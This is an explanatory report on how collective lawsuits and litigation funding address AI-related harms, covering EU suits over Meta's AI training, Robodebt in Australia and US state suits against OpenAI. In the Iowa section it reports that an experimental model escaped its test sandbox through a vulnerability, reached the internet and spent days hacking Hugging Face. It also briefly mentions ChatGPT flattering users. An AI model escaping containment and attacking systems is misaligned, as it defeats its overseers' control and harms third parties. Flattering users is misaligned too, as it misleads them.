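Andrew Prismall could repay his funder only by winning damages for the hospital patients he represented. In the European Union, approved non-profit bodies can instead ask a court to stop a company's conduct, without claiming money or proving that anyone suffered a loss. Two of them did so in 2025, after Meta announced it would train its AI models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

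On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on European adults' public posts and comments and their exchanges with its AI assistant. Training would start on 27 May. Meta offered users a form for objecting but did not ask for their consent. It relied instead on its "legitimate interest", a ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that lets a company use personal data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. In a letter to Meta, Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, called this reasoning "highly questionable" and pointed out that the EU's highest court had already refused to let Meta rely on the same ground for personalised advertising.

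### Two emergency applications in Germany

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, was the first to go to court. On 12 May it asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court to ban Meta from training on public posts, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It didn't need an investor because it is state-funded, according to Techlife News' *German Consumer Group Loses Bid to Halt Meta's AI Data Use* (2025).

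The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day. It accepted that the association could sue, but concluded after a quick examination that the training was lawful. It reasoned that users could make their posts private or object, and that anyone who had posted since June 2024, when Meta first announced such a plan, should have expected the training. The association had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The judges read that rule to cover only data that a company links to the same person.

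The hardest question concerned people who appear in someone else's posts. Some of those posts would reveal details that the GDPR specially protects, such as a person's health. The judges held that in AI training the ban on using such details applies only once the person asks the company to remove them. This reading of EU law is debatable, and the judges could not refer it to the EU's highest court in an emergency case. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* notes that a full trial could end differently. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) says that the association could decide whether to bring one. The association does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

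The law professor Pesch (2025) argues in *AI hot mess*, her critique of the case, that the judges gave too much weight to a one-page press release from Ireland's data protection regulator, published the night before the hearing. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the association's side. They told her that Hamburg's regulator had announced in court that he would start an urgent procedure against Meta. After the judgment, he publicly gave up any such plan in favour of a consistent European position. The association's quick defeat therefore seems to have also ended the prospect of urgent action by Hamburg's regulator.

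Meta began training on 27 May. A month later Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), a Dutch non-profit foundation that sues technology companies, applied for a similar order in northern Germany. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed the application on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. It held that a matter is no longer urgent if an association has more than a month's notice and could apply earlier, but waits for the conduct to begin. SOMI filed 74 days after Meta's announcement, whereas Verbraucherzentrale NRW had filed after 28. The judges also found that the training includes children's data whenever adults post about children, according to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*, but they did not decide whether that was lawful.

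Requiring speed in an emergency application is reasonable, but it favours organisations that already have money. Few outside funders could study a new legal question, agree terms and release money within a month. It isn't publicly clear who paid for SOMI's application.

### A third group that threatened to sue

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, sent Meta a formal demand to stop in May 2025. It planned to seek an EU-wide injunction and then, noyb said, perhaps damages in a separate class action. The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) quotes Schrems's suggestion that more than 400 million European users could each demand about €500, which would come to €200 billion. That figure is more useful as a threat than as a forecast, since it assumes that every user claims and every court agrees.

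EU rules require such organisations to publish their collective actions. noyb's list includes a case filed in June 2026 against a credit agency, but still shows the injunction against Meta as "Planned", with no court or filing date.

noyb had also complained to regulators in 11 countries in June 2024, when Meta announced its original plan. A complaint to a regulator costs far less than a lawsuit and carries no risk of having to pay Meta's lawyers. But noyb could not make the regulators hurry. noyb records one of the complaints as "Lost" after the Irish regulator's decision in March 2026, ten months after the training began.

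### Who can sue under the EU's collective actions law

The Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which EU countries have had to apply since June 2023, lets "qualified entities" sue over breaches of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR. To sue outside its home country, an entity must be non-profit, have protected consumers for at least a year, and be independent of any business with a financial interest in the case. noyb qualified in December 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Privacy Rights Group NOYB Now Qualified To Bring Collective Redress Actions* (2024).

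An American law firm that spots a profitable claim can find a client and start a class action. In the EU, the firm has to find an approved body that wants to bring the case. This keeps out claims whose only purpose is to earn fees, but whether anyone challenges a new AI practice can then depend on the priorities and budgets of a few dozen organisations.

An association that seeks an injunction doesn't have to sign up consumers or prove loss or negligence. If it seeks compensation, national law determines whether the suit is opt-in or opt-out, but consumers who live outside the country where the suit is brought must always opt in.

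Under the Directive, the losing side in a compensation suit pays the winner's costs, subject to each country's ordinary exceptions. Consumers in the group owe nothing unless their own misconduct added to the costs, so the association pays if it loses. For example, OLG Koblenz (2025), another higher regional court, dismissed a repayment claim by the federation of German consumer centres against one of the defendants and ordered the federation to pay his out-of-court costs. Governments must ensure that costs don't prevent associations from suing, for instance through public funding or lower court fees, but the Directive doesn't set an amount.

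It also does not require countries to allow third-party funding. Where a country allows it, a funder may not influence a compensation suit in ways that go against the consumers' interests, and may not fund a suit against one of the funder's competitors. The judge can order the association to change or refuse the funding, and can dismiss the case if the association doesn't comply.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland

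These rules leave countries a great deal of freedom, and an investor would see three quite different markets in the countries compared here.

| | Germany | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who a compensation suit covers | People who register | Dutch residents who don't leave, and usually only those foreigners who join | People who join |
| Lawyers' success fees | Mostly barred | Lawyers may not, in principle, work entirely for one | Lawyers may wait for a win, but may not charge a share of the damages |
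| Outside funders | At most 10% of what the defendant pays | No fixed cap, but a judge reviews the terms | Barred if the funder's only interest is profit |
| What the loser owes | Fees from a statutory scale | Usually a tariff well below the real cost | The winner's reasonable costs |

In Germany, the loser pays the winner's lawyers according to a scale based on the value in dispute, whatever the lawyers actually charged. The law caps that value at €250,000 for an injunction suit by an association and €300,000 for a compensation suit. If an association lost a €300,000 suit, it would owe less than €10,000 before tax for the defendant's lawyers in the first round in court. It would also have to pay the court's fees and its own lawyers, but it doesn't risk a costs order nearly as large as the one against Prince Harry in London.

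The association's own costs are therefore the larger problem. German lawyers can charge contingency fees only in limited situations, such as claims of up to €2,000 or cases the client would otherwise be deterred from bringing. A funder can pay instead, but the suit is inadmissible if the funder is promised more than 10% of the compensation.

Dutch law offers investors much more, because since 2020 a foundation has been able to seek damages for everyone affected in the Netherlands who does not opt out. *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA*, a guide to the Dutch act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that foundations rarely have enough money of their own and that membership fees seldom cover the shortfall. Most large suits therefore need a funder.

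Dutch judges examine the funding arrangement before they consider the claim. SOMI sued X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024 over data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech. In May 2026 the Amsterdam court told SOMI to prove that it had enough money and that its funders did not control the case. SOMI (2026) announced in October that it had passed this test, more than two years after filing and before any decision on whether X had broken the law. In a case against Airbus, judges turned away two foundations. *Groundbreaking judgement in Dutch collective opt-out proceedings against Airbus*, by the litigation funder Deminor, interprets the ruling as excluding foundations that a commercial party sets up solely to litigate and that are not sufficiently independent of it.

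A foundation must also have genuine backing from the people it represents. The Dutch Supreme Court held this in July 2026, according to La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026), in The Privacy Collective's suit against Oracle and Salesforce over the personal data of ten million Dutch internet users. Such backing is hard to show when most of those affected don't know a company has used their data.

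Judges also look at the funder's fee. Ploum's *Netherlands Litigation Funding 2025* (2025) describes guidance from the Amsterdam court that a fee may be excessive if it is a fixed percentage regardless of the size of the damages and the number of people who share them. The concern is understandable, since a funder's work doesn't double when the class doubles in size. But a funder that can't predict its fee will want a higher return or a lower-risk case.

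Ireland is the hardest of the three for investors. In *Persona Digital Telephony v Minister for Public Enterprise* (2017), its Supreme Court held that a funder with no other interest in a dispute could not pay for it in return for a share of the proceeds. The Irish act that carries out the Directive allows outside funding only as far as existing law does. An association can charge at most €25 to each consumer who joins, so it would need 40,000 people to raise €1 million from these fees.

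Meta, Google and several other technology companies run their European businesses from Ireland. An association can sue them elsewhere, and the Cologne court accepted the case against Meta because it concerned people in Germany. But a company's home court can usually deal with harm throughout the EU, while courts elsewhere are often limited to people in their own country. An investor can pay for suits in several countries, but not for a single suit in Ireland that could cover the whole EU.

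The European Parliament asked for common rules on litigation funding in 2022, including a 40% cap on funders' share of an award, according to Chambers' *Litigation Funding 2024* (2024). Its members worried that funders could abandon a case halfway or take most of the money. After studying the market, the Commission indicated in late 2025 that it would not propose new legislation. A 40% cap would have changed little in Germany, where the limit is already much lower, or in Ireland, unless the rules had also required Ireland to admit funders.

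### Why associations ask for an order instead of money

A group that wants to stop AI training has good reasons to seek an injunction, which can protect every user at once and avoids arguments about how much each person lost. It also has reason to seek one before training ends, because a developer can't easily remove someone's posts from a finished model. PPC Land's *Meta faces legal battle as noyb sends cease and desist* reports that a court might order Meta to delete AI systems trained on unlawfully obtained data, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

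But an injunction, like the declaration that Lord Leggatt suggested in *Lloyd*, produces no money to pay an investor, so taxpayers, members and donors have to pay for such cases. Kramer, Tzankova and colleagues (2023), in *Utility, necessity, design and costs of a (revolving) litigation fund*, studied for the Dutch government whether a dedicated fund should support collective actions. A revolving fund pays for later cases with money it gets back from successful ones, so a fund that mainly backed injunctions would need regular new money.

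An injunction can still make a later compensation suit easier to fund. The Directive pauses the time limit on consumers' own claims while the injunction case is pending, and consumers can use the final ruling as evidence. Donors would then have paid to settle the novel legal question, much as *Garcia* settled an early question for American contingency firms. But the Cologne ruling made a damages claim over Meta's training harder to fund, because an investor would now have to explain why another court should disagree.

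The amount per person also matters. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can be damage under the GDPR without further harm, and suggested that €100 might be enough. The ruling is more generous to claimants than the UK Supreme Court's in *Lloyd*, but €100 is much less than the €500 Schrems mentioned. OLG Dresden's *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt* (2026) reports awards of €1,500 each to four Instagram users over Meta's tracking of people on other websites.

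Suppose a compensation suit costs €3 million to run and has a 30% chance of winning. The funder receives only its share of the damages, and adverse costs are negligible. A German funder taking 10% of the damages breaks even if a win would bring in €100 million, while a Dutch funder taking an assumed 20% needs €50 million.

| Damages per person | People needed in Germany | People needed in the Netherlands |
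|---|---|---|
| €100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| €500 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| €1,500 | 67,000 | 33,000 |

Affected users have to register to join the suit in Germany, while those in the Netherlands are included automatically, though a settlement there may pay only those who come forward. To reach €100 million at €100 a person, the German suit would need a million people to register over posts they had already made public, which seems very unlikely.

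Investors have instead funded a suit over Meta's tracking. An Austrian consumer association is suing in Hamburg for €5,000 for each adult and €10,000 for each person affected as a child. Particle.news' *Austrian-Backed Collective Action Filed in Hamburg Targeting Meta's Off-Platform Tracking* reports that the suit's funder, Padronus, will take 9.5% if the case succeeds, just under the German limit. Legal Funding Journal quotes a claim that the suit would be worth €25 billion if one in ten of the 50 million people affected joined. Padronus would then receive about €2.4 billion, so it could rationally fund the suit even with a low chance of winning.

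As of early December 2026, it appears that no court has awarded damages for AI training on Europeans' posts and no association has filed a collective suit seeking them. It is easier to persuade an investor to fund a suit over tracking, because such suits have a longer history in the courts and individual users have already won money in them.

### Product liability for software

An injured person in the EU may soon find it easier to sue over a defective AI system. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. In California, the families suing OpenAI are still litigating whether an AI system is a product. Under the directive, a developer can also be liable for a fault it introduces in a later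 update, and its terms of service can't exclude liability under the directive.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the new rules reduce the cost of doing so. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the judge to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the judge must presume that the product was defective. The judge must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

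Such presumptions are especially valuable under loser-pays rules. If a claim is worth €50,000, the claimant has a 40% chance of winning, and the two sides spend €40,000 and €30,000, then under full loser-pays the claimant would lose €22,000 on average by suing.

| Change | Claimant's expected result |
|---|---|
| No change | −€22,000 |
| Disclosure cuts the claimant's costs to €25,000 | −€13,000 |
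| A presumption raises the chance of winning to 60% | +€2,000 |
| Both | +€8,000 |

In this example the better odds help more than the cheaper evidence.

A chatbot's developer might argue that a harmful answer is information, which the Directive doesn't count as a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's highest court held under the old rules that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper defective. A family whose child had died would presumably reply that its complaint was about how the chatbot behaved over months, which is a matter of design. No court has yet decided this question under the new law.

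Even a strong claim may bring little money, because the Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm but largely leaves the amount of damages to national law. German courts often award around €10,000 to a parent for the grief of losing a child. Most German lawyers couldn't take a share of that as their fee, and a third of it would not pay for one expert. The parents would need savings, legal expenses insurance or a donor, much as the Tumbler Ridge parents would if they had to sue in British Columbia.

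Under the Directive, people can also claim compensation for damaged property and for lost or corrupted data that they don't use for work. The old rules excluded property losses below €500, but the Directive covers them, and associations can bring these claims collectively. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it would not have helped Jake Moffatt recover his air fare, or helped a rejected job applicant or the people whose posts Meta used.

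The proposed AI Liability Directive could have covered some of these harms. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognises. Judges could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a proven fault had caused a system's harmful output. Associations could also have brought such claims collectively. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and Parliament.

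Critics of the proposed directive argued that it overlapped with the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act. Its loss affects privacy and discrimination claims less than it might seem, because existing EU laws already shift part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Someone who loses money because a bank's AI system misjudged their finances is more affected, since without the directive they have to rely mostly on national fault rules.

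## Robodebt: an Australian class action over automated debt notices

Australia also has a loser-pays rule, yet about 394,000 people there were due money from a single class action over Robodebt, an automated system that told people on social security to repay debts they often did not owe. Many of them will be paid again under a second settlement. Robodebt applied a fixed arithmetical rule and used no machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because it repeated the same error across hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom lost too little to sue alone.

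Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government averaged people's incomes from tax records over the fortnights of a period and compared the average with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$2,600, even though the student reported everything correctly.

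People who could not explain the difference then had to repay the supposed debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government claimed an average of roughly A$4,100 per person and collected roughly A$2,000 from each person who paid.

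### Free reviews and two test cases

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The government did not appeal these decisions, but it kept averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security, so other people were unlikely to learn about them. The government could give up the few debts that people contested and keep collecting the rest.

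A court ruling would have been harder to ignore, but someone disputing A$4,000 could not sensibly risk having to pay the government's legal costs. In 2019 the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. The government also dropped its claim against the second woman, Deanna Amato, but she could still seek interest on the tax refund it had already taken from her. On 27 November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid. A private firm that depended on winning might not have brought another case after Masterton's.

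### The first class action

Eight days before that concession, the Melbourne law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action with Katherine Prygodicz as the lead claimant. The claimants argued that the government had been unjustly enriched by taking money it had no right to, and had been negligent. In May 2020 the government promised refunds, and it had paid back A$707.9 million by the time it settled the case.

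It is hard to say how much each case contributed to the refunds. Amato's case exposed the legal flaw in every debt based on averaged income, but it required the government to pay only her. The class action made the same argument for everyone, so refusing to repay the others would have been expensive.

After the refunds, the class action was mainly about interest. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, including A$8.4 million for legal costs. That left about A$260 each for the 394,000 people who qualified, before distribution costs. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members received nothing because the government had calculated their debts mostly from their own payslips and bank statements, and roughly 50,000 others received nothing because they had never paid anything towards their debts.

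Gordon Legal worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to cover the government's costs if the case failed. Murphy doubted that an outside funder would have backed the case, and thought it could not have gone ahead without the firm's promise.

Most Australian lawyers cannot charge a share of what the client recovers. A firm that is paid only if it wins can usually add at most 25% to its ordinary fees. The table shows how little this offers a firm that must also pay the other side's costs if it loses. It values the firm's time at full rates and assumes that each side spends A$8 million.

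| The firm's pay if it wins | Fee | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fees plus 25% | A$10 million | 89% |
| 20% of A$112 million | A$22.4 million | 53% |
| 20% of A$475 million | A$95 million | 16% |

Gordon Legal may well have thought its chances were good enough, given how often the tribunal had rejected averaging. Few claims over a new technology would be that strong. Payment by the hour, like the lodestar fee in *Bartz*, gave Gordon Legal little financial reason to hold out for more, though nothing suggests that it settled for too little on the evidence it had. The barrister whom the court appointed to represent class members called the result very favourable.

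### What the Royal Commission added

In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the system was unlawful. He thought a massive "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

In August 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The commission made thousands of documents public, many of which Gordon Legal had not seen when it settled. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the commission's main findings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and, falsely,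 that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission also found that an ombudsman's report on the system resulted from deception involving the department.

These documents supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were exceeding their powers and would probably cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, more than three years after it was approved. The government agreed to a new settlement before the court heard them. Attorney-General Rowland said in her announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

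Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, on top of the original A$112 million. The new compensation is more than four times the first settlement, for largely the same people and the same error. Most of the increase is probably due to what the commission uncovered.

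The commission could not award compensation, and the class action had ended before its lawyers saw the most damaging evidence. Governments can often withhold legal advice and cabinet papers in litigation, which may partly explain why the lawyers had not seen that evidence. Few people harmed by a private company's AI system can expect a public inquiry to gather evidence for them.

The second settlement is harder to claim from than the first. People did not have to register in 2021, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would get nothing. About 116,000 people registered, or roughly 34%, and Beach later accepted some late registrations. He acknowledged that many class members probably struggle with any bureaucracy. Most of those eligible can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and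 an individual assessment, which can bring up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness alone. Any money left over goes back to the government.

### Why a case like this is easier to bring in Australia

Since 1992, Australia's Federal Court has allowed opt-out class actions over almost any kind of claim. At least seven people must have claims that arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial question. The judge can answer that question for everyone and deal with individual differences later. In Robodebt the shared question was whether averaging was lawful, and the settlements sorted people into categories according to how the government had calculated and collected their debts. The claim over the Royal Free patients' records failed in England partly because the law there did not allow for such differences. If an Australian class action fails, only the lead claimants can owe the defendant's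 costs, so a firm or funder has to protect just a few people from them.

Litigation funding also has a more secure legal basis in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Australia Litigation Funding* (2024) explains that the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held in *Fostif* (2006) that third-party funding was not in itself against public policy or an abuse of the courts.

A funder's contract binds only the people who sign it, as Clayton Utz's *Certainty for class action funders as High Court greenlights common fund orders* (2025) points out. Suppose 10,000 people are each owed A$5,000, and 1,000 of them have promised a funder 25%. The funder would receive A$1.25 million from a A$50 million recovery, which might not cover the cost of the case. A common fund order lets the funder take a percentage of the whole class's recovery, which at 25% would be A$12.5 million. A funding equalisation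 order leaves the funder with A$1.25 million but spreads that amount over all 10,000 people, so each pays A$125 instead of 1,000 of them paying A$1,250 each.

In 2019 the High Court held that judges could not order the whole class to contribute to a funder's return (a common fund order) at the start of a case. On 6 August 2025, in *Kain v R&B Investments Pty Ltd*, it confirmed that the Federal Court can make these orders for funders when a case settles or ends in judgment. A funder therefore has to invest before it knows whether a judge will make such an order, or how much the class will have to contribute.

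The High Court also held unanimously that the Federal Court could not make such an order for the claimants' own lawyers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Clouds over Blue Sky* (2025) explains that this would have broken the ban on contingency fees in New South Wales, where the case began. So a law firm that takes all the risk itself, as Gordon Legal did in 2019, can't get the percentage that an outside investor can.

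The state of Victoria is the exception, according to Allens' *High Court clarifies limits on class action common fund orders* (2025). Since 2020 its Supreme Court has been able to make group costs orders, which give the claimants' law firm a percentage of whatever the class recovers and, in return, require the firm to pay any adverse costs. Such an order could move a firm in Gordon Legal's position from the first row of the table above to the second or third, but Gordon Legal had sued in the Federal Court before Victoria's law took effect.

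### Paying the funder of the second case

Gordon Legal had a funder, Omni Bridgeway, when it reopened the settlement. Omni Bridgeway asked for a common fund order of 15% of the compensation, or A$71.25 million, although its contracts with the lead claimants set the rate at 20%. The funder could not insure against adverse costs for the first stage, and Beach accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case.

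Beach still awarded Omni Bridgeway only A$35 million, or 7.4% of the settlement. The funder had split its commitment into two stages and could have withdrawn after the first, which had a budget of A$2.3 million. It spent much of its money after the mediation that produced the settlement, when there was far less risk. Beach therefore based the award on a multiple of what the funder had invested. The award was about 5.2 times the A$6.7 million the funder had paid in legal fees and insurance premiums. It had asked for nearly 11 times that amount.

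If Omni Bridgeway also got its own money back after a win, A$35 million was generous on Beach's view of the risk. Losing the first stage would have cost the funder about A$4.6 million, including the government's costs, so it needed a 12% chance of success to break even. The funder put its initial exposure at A$8.9 million, which would raise the break-even chance to 20%. But it had to decide in 2024, without knowing how large the compensation would be.

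Omni Bridgeway argued that paying funders a multiple of what they invest discourages cheap, early settlements. Beach replied that the claimants and their lawyers could deal with that problem, and that courts could disallow inflated spending. He also called the case an outlier that should not put funders off. It may still do so, because a judge could now treat the quick settlement of a risky case as a reason to pay the funder less.

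The claimants may not gain much from the lower commission. Their lawyer expected the fund to cover every fixed payment and nearly all of the individually assessed claims even with a 15% commission. Some of the A$36 million difference could therefore return to the government, which had argued for a lower commission.

### Whether funders take new kinds of case

Murphy doubted that a funder would have backed the first Robodebt case, and a funder backed the second only after a public inquiry had gathered the evidence. This fits a common objection that funders prefer large, safe claims. *Third Party Litigation Financing in Australia*, a critical submission to an inquiry into access to justice, argues that funding helps people reach court only to a limited extent and makes class actions bigger. In *Market-Based Law Development*, Sabbeth argues more broadly that relying on the market in the United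 States steers lawyers' efforts away from the legal problems of the poor.

The best-known Australian evidence points partly the other way. *A Market for Justice* (Abrams and Chen, 2013) uses data from IMF Australia, now Omni Bridgeway, which then had more than half the market. IMF funded 113 cases from 2001 to 2010, with claims totalling more than A$1.5 billion. It accepted only about one in seven of the cases it considered.

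The researchers measured a case's legal importance by its later citations. Among cases with published judgments, those IMF funded were cited 11.0 times on average, compared with 4.6 for those it considered but did not fund. Chen (2015), in *Can Markets Stimulate Rights?*, also reports that higher courts overturned funded cases less often than comparable ones. He offers a model in which funders prefer novel issues because their expertise is most useful where the law is uncertain.

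The citation gap is large but rests on few cases, as Abrams acknowledges in *Third Party Litigation Funding*. IMF may also have chosen cases that judges would have cited often anyway, perhaps because more money was at stake. The average funded claim was worth about A$13 million. These findings do not rule out the objection, because a claim that raises a new point of law can still be a good investment if it is large and the facts are easy to prove. The data also leave out harms that nobody brought to IMF because each person had lost so little.

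Abrams and Chen also found that in states and years where IMF spent more, the courts tended to spend more and resolve fewer cases. Abrams calls this finding tentative, since other differences between the states could explain it and the effect might fade as people adjust. Abrams and Chen had no data on settlements, so they could not test whether funding led more cases to settle or raised the amounts claimants received.

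## State attorneys general against OpenAI: suits that need no injured client

In the United States, state governments are suing AI companies, and they face fewer obstacles than private claimants. An attorney general, a state's chief lawyer, can sue a company under consumer protection law without finding an injured client. Eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Some, such as negligence and defective design, resemble the claims of the families suing in San Francisco. Others concern deceptive marketing, the collection of children's data, and public nuisance, which covers harm to public health. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from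 offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

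Texas followed on 23 October with two counts, one under its deceptive trade practices law and one under a law protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reports that Texas wants $10,000 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to block minors and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

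OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to its parental controls and other protections for teenagers. It also said state policies should apply to the whole industry, not one company.

### Harms without a paying client

The states allege several harms that no contingency firm could profitably pursue as standalone claims. A parent who subscribed to ChatGPT because of a misleading safety claim may have lost only the subscription price. Florida also objects to ads showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without disclosing that it makes mistakes. Few viewers could prove that the ads cost them anything. Someone whose critical thinking had declined would struggle to quantify the loss.

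Iowa's suit includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that the company had not checked whether its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The model had escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet.

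Hugging Face could sue over its own losses, but no contingency firm could earn a fee by suing over the danger that the next escaped agent poses to everyone else. Iowa's count and the proposed limits on self-improving models are therefore unusual attempts to use a lawsuit to address a risk before it causes an injury. They are also legally uncertain, because consumer protection laws mostly deal with dishonest selling, and a judge may doubt that those laws cover a failed test of a model that no consumer had bought.

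### What a state doesn't have to prove

Civil penalties let a state seek large sums over small losses. Under Florida's law, a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Suppose 100,000 Floridians each paid $20 a month for a year because of a misleading safety claim. Their combined loss would be at most $24 million, but if the court counted each customer as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Judges can award far less, and companies usually dispute what counts as a violation, but the state can seek the penalty without working out what each customer lost.

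Those customers would have trouble suing for the $24 million themselves because of OpenAI's arbitration clause and class-action waiver. Neither binds a state that never agreed to OpenAI's terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue on behalf of an employee who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency had not signed it. A California appeals court applied the same reasoning in 2023 to state officials suing Uber and Lyft.

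A state also sues in its own name, so it doesn't need a certified class, which would be hard to get for chatbot users. It can more easily keep its case in its own courts. Companies can often move large class actions to federal court, but in *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the federal law on mass claims did not let them move a state's suit over its consumers' losses. Florida also expressly disclaimed any federal claim to help keep its case in state court.

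Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. On 12 June, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, asking about its advertising, its treatment of minors and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A private claimant usually has to file a case, and often defeat a motion to dismiss, before seeing a company's internal records.

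### Who pays the states' lawyers

States don't need outside money to sue, but many attorneys general have small staffs, and some hire private firms for a contingency fee. The practice became famous in the tobacco cases. Smokers had sued for decades and nearly always lost, partly because juries blamed them for smoking and the companies outspent them. In 1994 Mississippi sued for what it had spent treating sick smokers, and private lawyers financed the case. Nearly every other state followed, and the settlements came to hundreds of billions of dollars.

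The fees caused a scandal in Texas. Outside lawyers received $3.2 billion after a $17 billion settlement, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. The attorney general, Dan Morales, tried to steer $500 million of it to a friend who had done very little work. Morales later pleaded guilty to related corruption charges and went to prison.

States used private firms again in the opioid cases. Florida's law caps contingency fees at $50 million, but Legal Newsline's *Private lawyers pocket $73 million in Florida's opioid case* reports that more than $70 million went to one firm. The attorney general argued that the cap didn't apply because the opioid companies had paid the fees.

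Private lawyers are also working on the OpenAI suits. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the firm as Florida's outside counsel. Its partner Ashley Keller also represents Texas, together with Tony Buzbee, who defended the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, at his impeachment trial. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued on 14 October share the same counsel. No fee agreement for any of these suits appears to be public, so it isn't clear whether the lawyers are working for a contingency fee, at what rate or under what control.

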